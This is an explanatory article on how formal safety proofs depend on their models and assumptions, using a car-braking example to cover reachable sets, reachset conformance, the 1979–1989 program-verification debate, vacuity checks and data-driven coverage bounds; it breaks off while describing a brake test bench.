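# Specification gaps in formal verification: what a safety proof assumes about the states a system can reach

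## What a formal safety guarantee says

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system behaves as its designers require. The system may be a computer program, a chip, or a machine controlled by a program, such as a car. Testing covers only some inputs, while a proof covers every input or every possible sequence of events, which matters when there are too many to try one by one. Intel, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon use such methods, as Wing noted in *Trustworthy AI* (2020). A formal safety guarantee is a proof that the system never enters a forbidden situation, such as a collision between two cars.

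A safety proof applies to a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings, which engineers call the model. Wing writes the task as M ⊨ P, "M satisfies P", where M is the description of the system and P is the property to prove. If the system interacts with its environment, the task becomes E, M ⊨ P, where E describes the environment. For a braking controller, E would describe the road and the other traffic. The specification consists of the property and the assumptions under which it is to hold. Wing points out that whoever does the proof has to assume that E and P are correct. If either is wrong, the proof can still be valid without protecting the real system. A specification gap is a difference between what the specification states and what the real system does or its users need.

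### States, transitions and invariants

A state describes everything the model represents about the system at one moment. Suppose a car is driving towards a stationary obstacle. Its state consists of the gap *g* to the obstacle in metres, the speed *v* in metres per second, and the time *r* in seconds until the brakes take hold. A transition is a step from one state to another, such as the execution of an instruction in a program or the passage of a little time for the car. *Road to safe autonomy with data and formal reasoning* (2017) describes emergency braking in much the same way, with a "cruise" mode at constant speed, a "brake" mode, and a reaction time between them.

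A model may allow several transitions from the same state. In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) verified a rule for the distance between self-driving cars. In their model, a car at a safe distance may choose any acceleration within its physical limits, so their proof covers every controller that stays within those limits.

The reachable set contains all states a system can get into from its allowed starting states. The unsafe set contains the states it must never enter, which for the car are those with *g* below zero. The model is safe if the two sets share no states.

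Several methods can show that a model never enters the unsafe set. In model checking, a program checks a finite-state model against the property and, if the property fails, can return a counterexample, which is a run of the model that ends in the unsafe set. In theorem proving, a person or a program writes a proof and a computer checks its steps. Reachability analysis computes a set that encloses everything the model can do and compares it with the unsafe set. According to *Chemical Case Studies in KeYmaera X* (2022), theorem provers are very general but require much work from their users, while reachability tools are commonly limited to a specific case, a bounded period of time or a conservative approximation of the motion.

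Theorem provers usually prove safety with an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every transition preserves. By induction, the invariant holds in every reachable state, however long the system runs. Strauss and Mitsch use a proof rule with three obligations: the starting conditions imply the invariant, the invariant implies safety, and any round of control and motion that starts in a state satisfying the invariant also ends in one.

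The car with the obstacle ahead is simple enough to do by hand. Its designers assume that the brakes take hold 0.5 s after the obstacle appears and then slow the car by 8 m/s². At 20 m/s the car covers 0.5 × 20 = 10 m before it brakes and 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 m while braking, 35 m in all. For any speed the rule is to keep

*g* ≥ 0.5*v* + *v*²/16.

The invariant is *g* ≥ *vr* + *v*²/16, where *g* is the gap in metres, *v* is the speed in m/s and *r* is the remaining reaction time in seconds. When the obstacle appears, *r* is 0.5 and the invariant is the same as the rule. During the reaction time the speed is constant, so the gap and the term *vr* both shrink by *v* metres each second. Once the brakes are on, *r* is zero, and at a deceleration of 8 m/s² the term *v*²/16 also shrinks by *v* metres each second. Both sides therefore shrink at the same rate until the car stops, and the invariant continues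 to hold. The right-hand side is never negative, so the gap is never negative. "At 20 m/s, keep a gap of at least 35 m" is therefore provably safe in the model.

### Sets that are too large on purpose

For a model this small, the reachable set is easy to write down. In general, one computes it step by step, applying the law of motion to the set of starting states and then to each resulting set. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) note in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* that exact reachable sets can be computed only in special cases. Tools therefore compute an over-approximation, a set that contains the exact reachable set and usually more.

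Including these extra states does not make the proof unsound. If the larger set does not overlap the unsafe set, neither does the exact set inside it. If the larger set does overlap the unsafe set, the system may still be safe, since the overlap may consist entirely of states that it never reaches. *Power System CBFs* (2026), on the control of electricity grids, calls a certificate of this type "sound and one-sided". *Safe & Robust Reachability Analysis of Hybrid Systems* (2017) explains that the only error over-approximation can introduce is to class a safe system as unsafe.

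That error can still keep a safe rule from being certified. Suppose the brakes always deliver 8 m/s², but the analysis allows for anything between 6 and 8. At 6 m/s² the car needs about 43 m to stop from 20 m/s, so the computed set for a 35 m gap includes collisions and the tool does not certify the rule, even though it is safe. Looser sets make safety harder to prove, so *Online Data-Driven Safety Certification for Systems Subject to Unknown Disturbances* (2023) recommends tight ones.

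### Two containments

So far everything has taken place inside the model. To protect a real car, the proof needs a relation between the model's states and the car's. The car too has a reachable set: all the combinations of gap and speed that it can actually get into. To prove that harm is never reached,

the reachable set of the real system must lie inside the reachable set of the model.

Lützow and colleagues call a model with this property reachset-conformant. If the model's reachable set contains the real system's and doesn't overlap the unsafe set, the real system can't reach an unsafe state either. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) describes reachset conformance as both necessary and sufficient for transferring safety properties from a model to its target. It is necessary for transferring every safety property, because any state the real system reaches outside the model's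 set could be one that somebody has declared unsafe. For one particular unsafe set, the real system might leave the model's set and still avoid the unsafe states.

A safety rule such as "keep at least 35 m" involves another pair of sets. The permitted set contains the states that the rule allows. The truly safe set contains the states from which the real system can still avoid harm. To rely on the rule,

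the permitted set must lie inside the truly safe set.

Whether a state is in the truly safe set depends on what happens later, but a car can check only its current state. Safety rules therefore use a condition on current positions and speeds in place of a claim about everything that happens next, and Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, regards this as the crucial feature of such rules. One way to find a suitable condition is to start from the unsafe set and work backwards in time, collecting every state from which the system could end up there. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) explains that states outside this backward reachable set are safe. But the computation uses a model, so it yields the truly safe set only if the model describes the brakes correctly.

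The containments point in opposite directions because the two sets are used differently. The model's reachable set lists what might happen, so that someone can check it for harm. Including a state that can't occur causes at worst a false alarm, but omitting one that can occur may mean missing a crash. The permitted set lists what the car may do, so omitting something safe restricts the car's movement somewhat, while including something unsafe may allow a crash. A cautious engineer therefore overestimates what can happen and underestimates what the car can safely be allowed to do.

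Now let it rain. On the wet road the brakes manage only 4 m/s². From 20 m/s the car still covers 10 m before it reacts, but then needs 20²/(2 × 4) = 50 m to stop, 60 m in all. At the moment the obstacle appears, the two sets are

permitted: *g* ≥ 0.5*v* + *v*²/16

truly safe: *g* ≥ 0.5*v* + *v*²/8.

The proof is as valid as it was on a dry road, but the rule permits every state with a gap between the two bounds, and all of these states are unsafe. The range between the bounds is *v*²/16 metres wide: about 6 m at 10 m/s, 25 m at 20 m/s and 56 m at 30 m/s. A driver who follows the rule at 20 m/s with a gap of exactly 35 m hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s (roughly 50 km/h), with half of the car's initial kinetic energy left.

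The same crash is a failure of reachset conformance. In the model, every state with the brakes on satisfies *g* ≥ *v*²/16, so a car still doing 14 m/s has at least 12 m in front of it. The real car is doing that speed with no gap left. Its state lies outside the model's reachable set, so the proof does not cover it. A model that allowed any deceleration between 4 and 8 m/s² would contain both the dry stop and the wet one, and its rule would require a gap of 60 m at 20 m/s.

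A deceleration of 4 m/s² is a bad but realistic case. The Queensland Government's *Stopping distances on wet and dry roads* gives an average family car at 70 km/h a braking distance of 27 m in the dry and 40 m in the wet, equivalent to decelerations of about 7.0 and 4.7 m/s². *muSync-GS* (2026), a system for generating driving video, uses a friction coefficient of about 0.35 in its heavy-rain setting, equivalent to about 3.4 m/s². According to the Highway Code's *Driving in adverse weather conditions (226 to 237)*, British drivers should expect at least double the dry stopping distance in the wet, and up to ten times as much on ice or snow. However, *Decelerations for Vehicles with Anti-Lock Brake Systems (ABS) during Wet-to-Dry Transitions* (Miller, King and Siegmund, 2025) reports tests in which two late-model cars braked considerably better on wet roads than the historical figures suggest.

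### Abstract and operational guarantees

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, put the dependence into a formula, which they drew up for a survey of 104 papers on machines under computer control. They distinguish four things: the real system *w*, the environment *e* in which it operates, the model *m*, and the offline material *x* that went into the design, such as test logs or training data. An abstract guarantee Ĝ is a property of *m* and *x*. An operational guarantee G is a property of *w* and *e*, a claim about the deployed machine that observation could refute. An assumption A is a condition on all four together, *u* = (*w*, *e*, *m*, *x*), and it must be possible both for A to hold and for A to fail. Then

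(*m*, *x* ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (*u* ⊨ A) ⇒ (*w*, *e* ⊨ G).

In words, an abstract guarantee plus true assumptions yields an operational guarantee.

For the car, *m* is the law of motion with a 0.5 s delay and 8 m/s² braking, and *x* might be the dry-track braking tests that gave the designers the 8 m/s² figure. Ĝ is the theorem that the gap in the model never falls below zero. A is the claim that this car on this road brakes at 8 m/s² or more within half a second, that the obstacle stands still, and that the sensors measure gap and speed correctly. A holds on a dry road, so G follows. If the road is wet, A is false, and the implication no longer establishes whether G is true or false. A car 70 m from the obstacle would still stop in time, but the theorem does not prove that it would.

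Real braking rules carry more assumptions than this one. The rule that Strauss and Mitsch verified belongs to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, a framework that researchers at Mobileye and Intel devised for automated driving. It deals with a car that follows another moving car. The worst case has the rear car accelerating throughout its response time ρ and then braking gently, while the front car makes an emergency stop. The gap must exceed

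*v*ᵣρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*ᵣ + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*ᵣ) − *v*₁²/(2*b*₁),

or zero if that is larger, where *v*ᵣ and *v*₁ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, *a* is the rear car's greatest acceleration, *b*ᵣ its braking rate and *b*₁ the greatest braking rate of the front car. With the example values that Hasuo quotes (0.3 s, 2 m/s², 4 m/s² and 8 m/s²), two cars at 20 m/s need about 34 m between them.

Hasuo's proof of this rule requires *b*ᵣ to be smaller than *b*₁. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examined what happens without this condition. The formula compares the places where the two cars stop. If the rear car has much better brakes, its calculated path can pass through the front car and still end behind it. They point out that in reality "this is a crash", and they added a term to the formula for such cases.

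Other assumptions concern the world outside the cars. Hasuo excludes the case where a comet hits the front car and stops it dead, because he says nobody would hold the rear car responsible. This settles who is to blame, but the cars can still collide. Koopman and colleagues list more ordinary exceptions: a lead car that slides backwards down an icy hill, a sudden change in friction, brakes that fade with heat, and a car that cuts in too close.

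A car that accounted for all of this by always keeping the worst-case distance would be safe but nearly useless. Koopman and colleagues calculated the required gap for two cars at 25 m/s under various ranges of braking ability and got figures from 1.4 m to 727.2 m. They propose instead to divide the operating conditions into many narrow domains, such as flat dry road or icy hill, and to prove a safe distance for each. The car may still select a domain that doesn't match the road. In Li and colleagues' terms, the proposal gives each domain its own Ĝ and moves the uncertainty into A, which doesn't remove it but lets engineers assign it a probability.

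### The trusted base

A guarantee depends partly on the proof and its tools. The trusted base is everything that is not itself proved but must be correct for the guarantee to hold. The idea comes from computer security, where Rushby introduced the "trusted computing base" in 1981, according to *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) argues that no proof about a real artefact is self-contained. Its own trusted base includes the theorem prover, the processor's conformity to its official description, an unverified program that links pieces of code, and the underlying operating system.

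*QED at Large*, following the logician Pollack, divides trust in a proof into a formal and an informal part. The formal part is whether the proof follows from the rules of the logic. For this, people rely on a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if its steps obey those rules. *A Survey on Theorem Provers in Formal Methods* (2019) describes the de Bruijn criterion, which says that correctness should rest on a checker small enough for people to inspect. The checker in the prover HOL Light, for example, has only several hundred lines of code.

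Proof checkers occasionally fail. On 28 July 2026 the developers of Lean (2026), a widely used proof assistant, fixed a bug that let a malicious program make the checker accept a proof of any statement. A bogus disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, had exploited it. According to the *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, the same file also passed a week-old version of an independent checker because of an unrelated bug. Exploiting the Lean bug required bypassing Lean's normal input checks, so it casts little doubt on proofs written in good faith.

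Whether the theorem means what its readers think it means is an informal question that no proof checker can settle. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified xv6, a small operating-system kernel, with a proof of about 1.6 million lines for 6,657 lines of code. Their theorem is about the bytes of the finished program, so readers don't have to trust the compiler. They still have to trust the proof checker and the model of the computer, which is built around an official formal description of RISC-V processors. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found and fixed a bug in that description during their work.

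Their theorem specifies which outputs the system may produce. If the user types "echo hello world", the only permitted reply is "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. The theorem does not require the system to produce any output, so a machine that never replied would satisfy it. To check that the theorem does not hold merely because the system produces nothing, Kaashoek and Zeldovich point to a simple test, which involves starting the system in an emulator, typing the command and seeing whether the words appear.

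## Why a proof cannot show that its model covers the real system

A proof derives statements from other written statements. To prove that a real car's reachable set lies inside the model's, somebody would first have to write down what the real car can do. That description would be another model, and whether it fits the car would be just as uncertain. A more detailed model may fit better, but people still have to check it against the car by driving the car and measuring what happens.

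A safety proof therefore depends on the empirical claim that its model includes every state the real system can reach. Between 1979 and 1989, computer scientists and philosophers argued about what this implies for program verification.

### The case against program verification

The dispute began with De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), who argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that verification was bound to fail. Their main reason was that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read its proof, retell it, generalise it and use it. Nobody, they argued, would do this for a 20,000-line verification of a 300-line program.

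"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) argues that no formal proof can cover the step from what people require of a program to the program itself, because the requirements are informal and the program is formal. If a verifier prints "VERIFIED", the programmer learns that the program agrees with its specification, but not within what limits it will work or what happens outside them.

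Even agreement between a program and its specification may be weak evidence. De Millo and colleagues pointed out that comparing the two has value only if people derived them independently. In practice, when the two disagree, programmers use one to correct the other. If both end up containing the same mistake, the proof can still succeed.

In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) describes how, on 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack because the moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. Smith sees no reason to think that a correctness proof would have exposed the problem. The designers had not thought of the moon, so they would have left it out of the specification as well as the program.

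In Smith's account, the model stands between the computer and the world. A correctness proof compares the program with a specification, and people write both in terms of the model. He says there is no theory of the relation between the model and the world. Simulation has the same limitation, because programmers build the simulated world from the model. He therefore wanted computer scientists to say "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

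In *Program Verification*, the philosopher James Fetzer (1988) distinguished algorithms, which are abstract and open to proof, from programs, which play a causal role in a physical machine. Knowledge of a physical machine comes from experience and could be wrong, so he concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance "is not even a theoretical possibility".

A year later Avra Cohn reached a more moderate conclusion from her experience verifying parts of Viper, a microprocessor that researchers at the British Ministry of Defence had designed for uses such as controlling nuclear power plants. In *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, she observes that people can prove things about formal descriptions of a chip and of the intention behind it, but cannot prove that those descriptions are accurate, because logic cannot be applied to the chip or the intention itself.

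Cohn's work turned up errors in the two most abstract descriptions of Viper. The manufactured chips did not have these errors, apparently because the manufacturer had worked from different design documents. The errors did no harm, but they show that the descriptions could differ from the chips, and the proofs would have missed a fault that was present only in the chips. Cohn also swapped the names of two lines when she translated a block diagram into logic. She derived plausible results from the faulty version and found the mistake only later, during an unsystematic inspection.

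### The replies

Some defenders of verification had already accepted the logical objection. In one of the letters printed as *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979), W. D. Maurer separated program correctness (whether the program satisfies its specification) from specification correctness (whether the specification is what the users wanted). Only program correctness can be proved, and according to Maurer, specification bugs usually outnumber program bugs. He expected verified programs to go wrong like workers who obey every rule slavishly, for example by sending out a cheque for $0.00 because nobody had ruled it out. But he didn't think this made the proof worthless, because even with a perfect specification, somebody still has to show that the program satisfies it.

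In the same exchange, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport compared testing to geometry before Euclid, when people could only check a theorem on a few diagrams. Commenting later on his *Letter to the Editor* (1979), he said that De Millo and colleagues had made excellent observations but drawn the wrong conclusions. He thought they had presented a false choice between sensible engineering without verification and a view of verification that only its most naive supporters held.

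Fetzer's article drew an angrier response, which the logician Jon Barwise tried to sort out in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*. Barwise discusses a reply by Bevier, Smith and Young (a different Smith), who argued that a physical logic gate behaves so much like the Boolean function that models it that the difference doesn't matter. They said that denying any relation between the two would mean denying that physical science is possible. Barwise held that all applied mathematics is conditional, in that its theorems carry over to the world if the model fits. He warned against the "Fallacy of Identification", the mistake of confusing a model with the thing it models. But he considered computers easier to model faithfully than most things, because people know quite well how they work.

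Lawrence Paulson, who works on proof assistants, similarly argues in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025) that Fetzer's argument is valid only against someone who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a proof covering all its functions, still test the code that the proof assumes is correct, the kernel's performance, and whether its interface is what they intended.

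These replies refute the claim that verification is impossible, but they are more convincing for chips than for the world around them. Engineers design a logic gate to behave like a Boolean function and throw it away if it doesn't, but nobody designs a road, a driver or the moon to match a formula. In a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson attributes virtually all accidents involving software to unsafe requirements, which, if she is right, puts the weak point outside the computer.

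Ladkin (1996) gives a narrower answer to Smith in *Limiting Program Verification*. Some programs compute purely mathematical functions, such as the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers. Because their subject is mathematics itself, they need no separate model of it. For hardware faults, Ladkin proposes a logical device. If programmers have proved that their program satisfies P, the requirement for the whole system can be "the hardware has failed or P". If P then turns out false, the hardware is at fault, and there is no point in asking the programmers to look for the error. However, a car whose brake controller has burnt out also meets this requirement, even if it hits the obstacle. Ladkin calls requirements "the logical weak point" and knows of no similar device for requirements that are themselves wrong.

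### What machine-checked proofs changed

De Millo and colleagues thought a proof was worthless unless people could read it. Proof checkers have largely resolved this objection. For example, readers of the very long proof for the xv6 kernel can leave the individual steps to the checker. The complaint that nobody had verified a working system is also out of date.

The logical objection still holds, because a checker tests a proof against the rules of logic and doesn't compare the model with the real system. Joshua Turner, another of the 1979 letter writers, noted that a specification encoded for a verifier is in effect a program, and that the people who write it are liable to make the usual programming errors. Part of the social objection also holds. Mathematicians who read a proof sometimes notice that a definition is odd or that the theorem isn't the one they wanted. When nobody reads the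 proof, these problems can't be caught that way, so it matters more that someone reads the specification carefully.

### Domain knowledge, specification and requirement

In 1997 the software researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson published a scheme that helps to locate the gap:

K, S ⊢ R

The requirement R is what people want to be true in the world. The domain knowledge K is what is true of the world whether or not the machine is there. S describes what the machine must do at its boundary with the world, where it receives and sends signals. ⊢ means that R follows logically from K and S. Zave and Jackson call only S the specification, but in the wider sense of a property plus assumptions, the specification also includes R and K.

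Smith once saw a tractor get into trouble at a junction because the lights changed for the cross traffic when it was only halfway over. Suppose that the junction is 30 m wide and that the controller waits five seconds between one road's red light and the other road's green. Then

R: vehicles from crossing roads are never in the junction together.

S: after one road's light turns red, the controller waits 5 s before turning the other road's light green.

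K: drivers enter only on green, and every vehicle clears the junction within 5 s.

R follows from K and S, but K holds only if every vehicle averages at least 6 m/s, or about 22 km/h. A tractor that enters at 4 m/s just before the light changes has covered 20 m when the cross traffic gets its green light, and it has 10 m to go. K is therefore false, even though the controller satisfied S and the logic is valid.

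The false alarm at Thule has the same structure. R is that the station reports an attack only if missiles are coming, S is that it reports one when the echoes match a certain pattern, and K is that only missiles produce such echoes. K was false because the rising moon also produced them.

The scheme splits the question of whether a system is correct into parts that need different kinds of evidence. A proof can show that a program satisfies S and that K and S together imply R. Only observation can show whether K is true, and only the people concerned can decide whether R is what they want.

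Stating K openly at least lets others examine it. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) describes a common way to do this for self-driving vehicles by writing the assumptions about the environment into a contract. The vehicle then has to behave as specified only while those assumptions hold. Later descriptions of a proof can easily leave such conditions out. Cohn's proofs about Viper assumed that nobody reset the chip in the middle of an instruction and that its time-out was never triggered. Her formal theorems stated these assumptions, but she warned that advertising material could easily omit them.

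### What observations can and cannot show

A single observed state outside the model's reachable set refutes reachset conformance. An example is the state of the car on the wet road when it is still doing 14 m/s with no gap left. No number of observations inside the set can prove conformance, because the next one may fall outside. A thousand stops on a dry road, for example, are compatible with a model that always brakes at 8 m/s², but they don't show how the car brakes in rain.

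Dobson and Randell, whom Barwise quotes, likewise concluded that a program's correct execution is a hypothesis that "can never be proven, only falsified". Paulson recalls Bertrand Russell's chicken, which the farmer feeds every day until he wrings its neck. A complete list of observations would settle the question, but knowing that the list was complete would require already knowing every state the real system can reach.

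People often fill the gaps between observations of physical quantities by assuming that behaviour changes smoothly. If a car takes 25 m to stop from 20 m/s and 30 m from 22 m/s, it should take a distance in between from 21 m/s. We can't make this inference about software, because changing a single bit can break a program. Paulson compares testing a computer to testing a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. Even for brakes, the inference covers only the conditions that the testers varied. Statistical methods can bound the probability of an escape if future conditions resemble the test conditions.

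An observation outside the model's set of states may not refute the model. If a sensor measures the gap to within half a metre, a reading 0.3 m outside the set may be a measurement error. If the system really did leave the set, that shows only that the proof doesn't cover what it did, not that the system is unsafe. Engineers can then widen the model to include the new observation, but the revised model needs fresh tests because they made it fit the existing data.

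Evidence about the permitted set is asymmetric in the same way. One unavoidable crash from a state that the rule permits shows that the permitted set isn't inside the truly safe set, but no number of safe journeys can show that it is.

### Limits of computation inside the model

Even if the model were perfect, its reachable set might be impossible to compute. A car is a hybrid system because it moves continuously and also switches between modes, such as cruising and braking. For some classes of hybrid system, such as timed automata, whose only continuous variables are clocks that all run at the same rate, an algorithm can always determine whether the model reaches its unsafe set. For hybrid systems in general, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case.

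The standard proof uses a hybrid system to imitate a simple computer with two counters. The computer can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1, and check whether a counter is at zero. Such a machine can be programmed to carry out any computation, so Alan Turing's work on the halting problem implies that no algorithm can determine, for every such machine, whether it will ever stop.

A hybrid system can represent a counter machine's count *n* by a physical quantity *x* = 2⁻ⁿ, so the count is zero when *x* equals 1. Adding 1 to the count means halving *x*. The system does this by lowering *x* by one unit per second while a second quantity *y* rises from zero by half a unit per second. When *x* reaches zero, *y* is half of what *x* was at the start, and the system switches modes. Subtracting 1 works the same way, except that *y* rises by two units per second. If the unsafe states are those in which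 the machine has stopped, an algorithm that could determine safety for every hybrid system could also determine whether any given counter machine will stop, which no algorithm can do.

This construction needs quantities of unlimited precision, so it doesn't prevent us from analysing a particular car. But it rules out a general tool that always finishes and is always right. A tool based on over-approximation that always finishes must raise some false alarms, because a tool that always finished and certified every safe model and no unsafe one would solve the undecidable problem. Simulation computes only some of the model's runs, so it can find a danger but can't exclude one.

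Over-approximation also gives little protection against a bad model, because it adds states close to the model's behaviour, and the real system may behave very differently. If the model's brakes always deliver 8 m/s², a tool may allow for rounding errors by including everything from 7.9 to 8.1 m/s². Braking on the wet road, at 4 m/s², is still far outside that range.

### Kinds of specification error

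Sometimes the model lacks a variable. Smith imagines a specification that requires a refrigerator to keep its inside between 3 and 6 °C, and a customer who runs a toaster inside it. If the model has no variable for heat released inside the refrigerator, no run of the model corresponds to this case. A missing variable can also make it impossible to state a harm. A refrigerator should not fling out projectiles when someone opens the door, but if the model contains only temperatures, the unsafe set cannot include this event.

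A model may also include a variable but bound it too narrowly, as with the tractor's crossing time or the braking rate on a wet road. Engineers can repair this comparatively easily by widening the bound and redoing the proof, but they usually have to accept a more cautious system.

In other cases the model omits an event. Viper's top-level specification covered the processing of instructions, but not an operator resetting the chip or the chip timing itself out when its memory fails. A proof against that specification can't show that Viper handles either event acceptably. Smith describes a more alarming omission in the American warning system. An operator had mistakenly loaded a training tape with a simulated Soviet attack onto a spare computer, which went into service when the main one had problems. The staff briefly took the simulation for a real attack.

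The model can also be accurate while the property is wrong. In Smith's example, the specification requires a program to split a number C into factors A and B such that A × B = C. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14. With the added requirement that neither factor be 1, the next version returns −1 and −14. If both factors must be greater than 1, the program has to find 2 and 7, but no answer exists for 13.

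Legal rules pose the same difficulty on a larger scale. A German traffic rule says that drivers who move left to overtake must not endanger anyone behind them. Sogokon and colleagues describe how researchers who formalised the rule had to decide for themselves what "endangered" means. A correct property can also cover only a fraction of what people require. Another group, working on pilotless aircraft, formalised three short passages from a set of British air regulations about 15,000 words long.

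Finally, a property can hold vacuously, regardless of the design's quality. For example, "Whenever an obstacle appears, the car stops before reaching it" is true in any model where no obstacle ever appears. Contradictory assumptions are worse because they make every property provable. If one assumption is that the brakes deliver at least 8 m/s² and another, because of a typing error, is that they deliver at most 6 m/s², no state satisfies both, and it can be proved both that the car never crashes and that it always crashes.

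In a mailing-list post headed *Fetzer*, Ladkin (2019) used an extreme case to refute Fetzer's claim that program verification is impossible. If the specification is logically equivalent to TRUE, the proof takes a single step. This answers the claim taken literally, but such a specification rules out nothing the program might do.

Missing variables, narrow bounds and missing events make K false, so measurements can reveal them. A wrong property is a mistake in R, and it is usually users who notice it. Richard Hill, who had worked on statistical software for ten years, wrote in one of the 1979 letters that users find such errors very quickly and that fixing them often means rewriting much of the system.

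### Checking for vacuity

Vacuity depends only on the model and the property, so software can check for it. One check uses a model checker to search for a witness, a run in which an obstacle appears and the car stops in time. If no such run exists, the proof was vacuous or the model is too restrictive. Another check replaces part of the property with something impossible. If the tool can also prove "whenever an obstacle appears, the car is both moving and at rest", then obstacles never appear in the model and the part about stopping had no effect on the result.

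Assumptions need to be checked separately, by finding at least one state that satisfies all of them. Zave and Jackson likewise asked for a proof that the domain knowledge K and the specification S are consistent with each other. Engineers can also deliberately break the model, for instance by removing the brakes, and see whether the proof fails as it should. The emulator test for xv6 similarly confirms that the system produces the output that the theorem only permits.

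A witness is only one run. If obstacles appear in the model only when the car is doing less than 5 m/s, the tool will find a witness even though the property is vacuous at every higher speed. These checks also miss properties that are meaningful but wrong. Smith's factoring program returns actual numbers, and a version that returned 3 and 5 for 14 would fail the proof, so the specification is not vacuous even though it accepts 1 and 14. The model of the car on a dry road also passes the checks, although its rule fails in the rain. Obstacles appear in the model, the assumptions are consistent, the car stops in time, and the proof fails if someone removes the brakes.

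## Testing a model against measured behaviour

Only measurements of a real car can show that its brakes are weaker in the rain than the model assumes. Engineers can take measurements before a system goes into service and broaden the model to include the behaviour they record. They can also keep measuring during operation to detect behaviour the model doesn't allow.

### Fitting a set to the data

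Engineers usually choose the equations with the smallest average error. This is a poor basis for a safety proof, because the real system will often deviate from the model by slightly more than the average error. Lützow and colleagues instead fit a model whose reachable set contains every recorded run.

The engineers start with a deterministic model, which they take from physics or fit to data. For the car, the model might be constant braking at 7.8 m/s². They then add uncertainty variables, which can take any value within fixed bounds at each time step. The braking rate becomes 7.8 + *w*, where *w* lies between −α and α. A computer then finds the smallest bounds that keep every measured run inside the model's reachable set at every time step. If the recorded stops had decelerations from 7.4 to 8.1 m/s², then α is 0.4 and the model allows anything from 7.4 to 8.2. A braking rule based on this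 model has to allow for braking as weak as 7.4 m/s², which raises the required gap at 20 m/s from 35 m to 37 m.

The bounds need to be small because a model with α = 100 would enclose every conceivable stop and prove nothing. Realistic models have several uncertainty variables, for disturbances, errors in the equations and sensor noise, and widening any of several bounds will often enclose the same data. The combination that gives the smallest reachable sets can be found by solving a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently. The method fixes the equations first because choosing them together with the bounds would be intractable.

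Reachset conformance compares the model and the system one moment at a time. That is enough for a proof that the system avoids certain states, but not for some other properties. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) gives the example of a pendulum at rest. In the paper's model, a single disturbance moves the pendulum to an angle of either *a* or −*a*, and it is still at that angle one step later. A real pendulum that was at *a* and then at −*a* would be inside the reachable set both times, although no run of the model does this. A proof that the modelled pendulum stays on one side would therefore not apply to the real one.

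To carry over such properties, engineers need trace conformance, which requires the model to be able to reproduce each whole sequence of outputs. Simulation conformance is stricter because the model must also reproduce the internal states, which engineers must measure. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff propose a method that can fit a model for any of these relations.

### How much coverage the data provide

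Because the next run may still fall outside the model, Lützow and colleagues work with coverage, the probability that all measurements from a new test case lie inside the model's reachable sets. If engineers fit *p* parameters to *n* test cases, then

expected coverage ≥ 1 − *p*/(*n* + 1).

Suppose the model has one parameter, α, which the engineers set to the largest deviation from 7.8 m/s² in *n* recorded stops. A new stop falls outside the model only if its deviation is the largest of all *n* + 1. If the new stop is of the same kind as the others, this happens with probability at most 1/(*n* + 1), so nine recorded stops are enough for a 90% probability that the model covers the new one. With *p* parameters, up to *p* of the *n* + 1 stops can determine the fit, and the probability that the new one is among them is at most *p*/(*n* + 1).

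For a model with 12 parameters, 119 test cases guarantee an expected coverage of 90%, and 11,999 cases guarantee 99.9%. Each additional nine in the guarantee, such as going from 90% to 99%, takes about ten times as many cases. Eight cases guarantee nothing, because the bound, 1 − 12/9, is negative.

Expected coverage is an average over all the data sets the engineers might have collected, so an unlucky data set can give lower coverage. Even 99.9% is modest for a safety claim. If each of a million cars brakes hard once a day, the bound allows about a thousand stops a day outside the model. The safety proof would not cover those stops, though not all of them would be crashes.

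The bound also requires the new test case to be exchangeable with the recorded ones. Test cases are exchangeable if every order of them is equally probable, so that only chance determines which one comes last. If engineers record 119 stops on dry roads in summer and the next stop is in the rain in November, the wet stop doesn't come last by chance. The bound then doesn't apply, and wouldn't even after 11,999 dry stops. An unfamiliar road surface also breaks exchangeability, as does an adversary who can study the model and search for an input that drives the system outside it.

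Engineers can deal with predictable variation by sampling test cases at random from the conditions in which people will use the car, but the guarantee then holds only on average over those conditions. If 5% of stops are in the rain, a model could fail on every wet stop and still have 95% coverage.

### The brake bench

Lützow and colleagues tried their method on a test bench that represents one front brake of an electric car. In each of eight test cases, T1 to T8, they brought the brake disc up to the equivalent of 100 km/h and then commanded a constant brake pressure of 54 bar. They recorded the actual pressure and the braking torque 100 times over 1.5 seconds.

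The test cases differed in temperature and in the condition of the brake's surface. Before each measured stop, the researchers ran the brake in with 20 milder stops, at temperatures from below 200 °C to above 400 °C. They sprayed the brake with water during the running-in for T6 and during the measured stop for T7. For T8, they wetted it and left it to corrode for several days.

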